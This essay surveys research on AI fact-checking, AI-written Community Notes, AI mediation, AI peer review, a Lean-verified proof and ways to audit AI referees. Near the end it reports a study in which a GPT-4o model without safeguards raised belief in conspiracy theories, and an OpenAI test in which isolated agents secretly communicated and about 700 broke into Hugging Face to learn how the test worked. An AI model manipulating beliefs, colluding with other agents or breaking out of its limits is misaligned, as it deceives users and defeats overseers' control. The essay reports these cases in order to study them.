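Many people already ask an AI about posts they doubt. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests on X between February and September 2025. Users sent them to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search tool.

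The answers are useful but far from certain. Wack and Warren report that a newer version of that study compared Grok's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 percent). On many of these posts, however, there was no agreed answer to match. The earlier version, based on 100 posts, had found a gap of almost ten points between the two rates.

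Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people had in earlier research. Grok did so even though Elon Musk owns it, which makes a simple bias in his favour less likely. But users choose which posts to check, so the results don't measure how accurate each party's posts are overall.

People have also begun to choose their AI fact-checker by party. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The two chatbots agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 percent one rated the post true and the other rated it false. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones do. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently when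 they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

AI systems also write some of X's Community Notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a program that wrote 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

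X displayed 13 percent of the AI's notes and 18 percent of the human ones, probably in part because the AI's notes usually came later. X let the AI write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and notes with few ratings get lower scores. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

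Miller and colleagues, from X's own team, report that AI writers have increased the number of displayed notes by 86 percent, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed one. But AI may also discourage volunteers. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from earlier trends. If volunteers stop rating notes, X loses the human judgement it uses to decide which AI notes to show.

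### Finding common ground

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a public question. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The group criticises the most promising statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's a little more than 56 percent of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

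People can endorse a statement without believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. For example, residents who disagree about whether a solvent has made their water unsafe might all endorse "the town should test the water every month". They would still disagree about whether it is safe, although the tests might later settle that. Volpe, a critic cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, thinks it is a mistake to design a discussion to produce consensus. A system that rewards agreement may hide disagreements that people need to discuss.

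These systems still take people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. That would let far more people take part, but people may not change their own minds when their representatives concede a point.

### Auditing research

AI can read far more papers than human reviewers can. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. All seven errors they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

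False alarms matter too, because a tool that flagged everything would catch every error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an error checker on published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers, or 83 percent. In a separate test, it found 60 percent of 90 planted errors. At these rates, if a paper contained ten errors, the checker would report about seven problems, six of them real, and miss four errors.

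In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems had false-alarm rates below 10 percent on papers without planted errors. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Of those made by the leading systems, 30 percent were false for astrophysics papers and 67 percent for machine learning papers.

These tools can be useful even to someone who distrusts them, because some of their reports are easy to check. If an AI reports that the percentages in a table add up to 112, anyone can add them up. But learning whether a finding holds still requires collecting new data, as in the SCORE project, which found that only half of the papers it tested replicated. An AI reviewer also can't tell from a paper alone whether the authors invented their data.

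### Proof by computer

Mathematics now has a check that requires no trust in the author. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib. They certified the proof as correct the day after its release,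 following several independent checks.

Lean has a small program at its centre, the kernel, that accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a famous mathematician, a chatbot or a fraudster wrote the step. Anthropic stood to gain from the result, but outsiders could run the check on their own computers. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, did so and confirmed the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

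People still have to trust Lean's kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem. Programmers have written separate checkers to guard against mistakes in the kernel, and Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. But people have to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure they mean what everyone thinks they mean. For example, Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a careless statement involving division can be true in Lean without being the claim its author intended.

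People can also check a proof without understanding it. At 40 lines a page, the original 17 million lines would fill 425,000 pages. A version posted on November 25, which Rubinstein's checks also confirmed, has 76,000 lines, or about 1,900 pages. Somebody could spend a year studying that. Until people do, mathematicians may know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why, or how to use the same ideas elsewhere.

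Most public disputes are about claims that nobody can state precisely enough to prove formally. A statistics office could prove in Lean that its software follows the formula for the price index, but it couldn't prove that its staff had visited the shops to collect prices.

### Who checks the referee?

An AI that settles disputes is another institution somebody could capture, and people can't tell from a conversation whether this has happened. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 1,092 people talk to a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it. Participants rated the AI about equally unbiased in both cases, and their trust in AI increased slightly more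 when it had promoted the theory.

The standard version of GPT-4o was about as good at raising people's belief in the theories as at lowering it. When told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points when promoting the theories, but still lowered it by 11.0 when debunking them. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. But a model's owner can remove such safeguards, much as xAI rewrote Grok's instructions.

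Rivals therefore need ways to check an AI's judgements for themselves. The simplest way is to have the AI show its evidence, as the tools that find errors in papers can do. But Wack and Warren found that only 30 percent of Grok's answers to fact-checking requests named a source or gave a link, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Rivals could also test the AI together. Suppose each of two parties submits 200 true claims that favour its side and that the other side accepts. The AI wrongly rejects 20 of one party's claims and 32 of the other's. A neutral AI would show a gap that large by chance about one time in twelve, so the result is weak evidence of bias. If each side submitted 2,000 claims and the error rates stayed the same, the AI would reject 200 and 320, a gap that a neutral AI would almost never show. Such a test can include only claims that both sides already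 accept, and an AI that treats those fairly might still slant its answers to disputed ones. The owner could also change the model after the test, so the parties would have to keep testing it.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a standard for questions without agreed answers. It compares how people's opinions change after talking to an AI with how they changed in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens heard balanced evidence and discussed it with each other. It covers 65 policy questions, and the six models tested had very similar effects. The comparison could reveal a model that pushes people in an unusual direction, but both sides would first have to accept that the polls' organisers were fair.

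*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes another option, in which both humans and AI write notes but only humans rate them. A slanted note then has to satisfy raters from opposing camps, though they may miss an error that appeals to both.

Using several AI referees helps only if they judge independently. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, to learn how the test worked. Even agents that never communicate may make the same errors if they run on the same model.

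Törnberg sets out seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents, and applies them to science:

- Anyone who submits papers has to contribute reviews.
- Editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal to somebody independent.
- Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important.
- Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and they record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.
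- Publication is provisional, and a correction also reaches later papers that relied on the mistake.
- People decide what the research is for and which risks are acceptable.
- The institution tests its own rules and changes those that fail.

He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that applies five of these principles and keeps a public log of its decisions. He presents the principles as hypotheses to test by giving similar groups of agents different rules. He also expects problems, such as agents writing superficial reviews to earn the right to publish, or appeals that repeat the original bias.

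Omissions would be the hardest slant for any of these checks to catch. When GPT-4o had to argue for conspiracy theories using accurate arguments, only about 6 percent of its checkable claims were plainly false, yet people's belief in the theories still rose. A rival checking each claim would have found little to object to. One remedy is for each side to ask its own AI what the other side's answer left out. Each side could then check the missing facts at their source, without trusting either AI.
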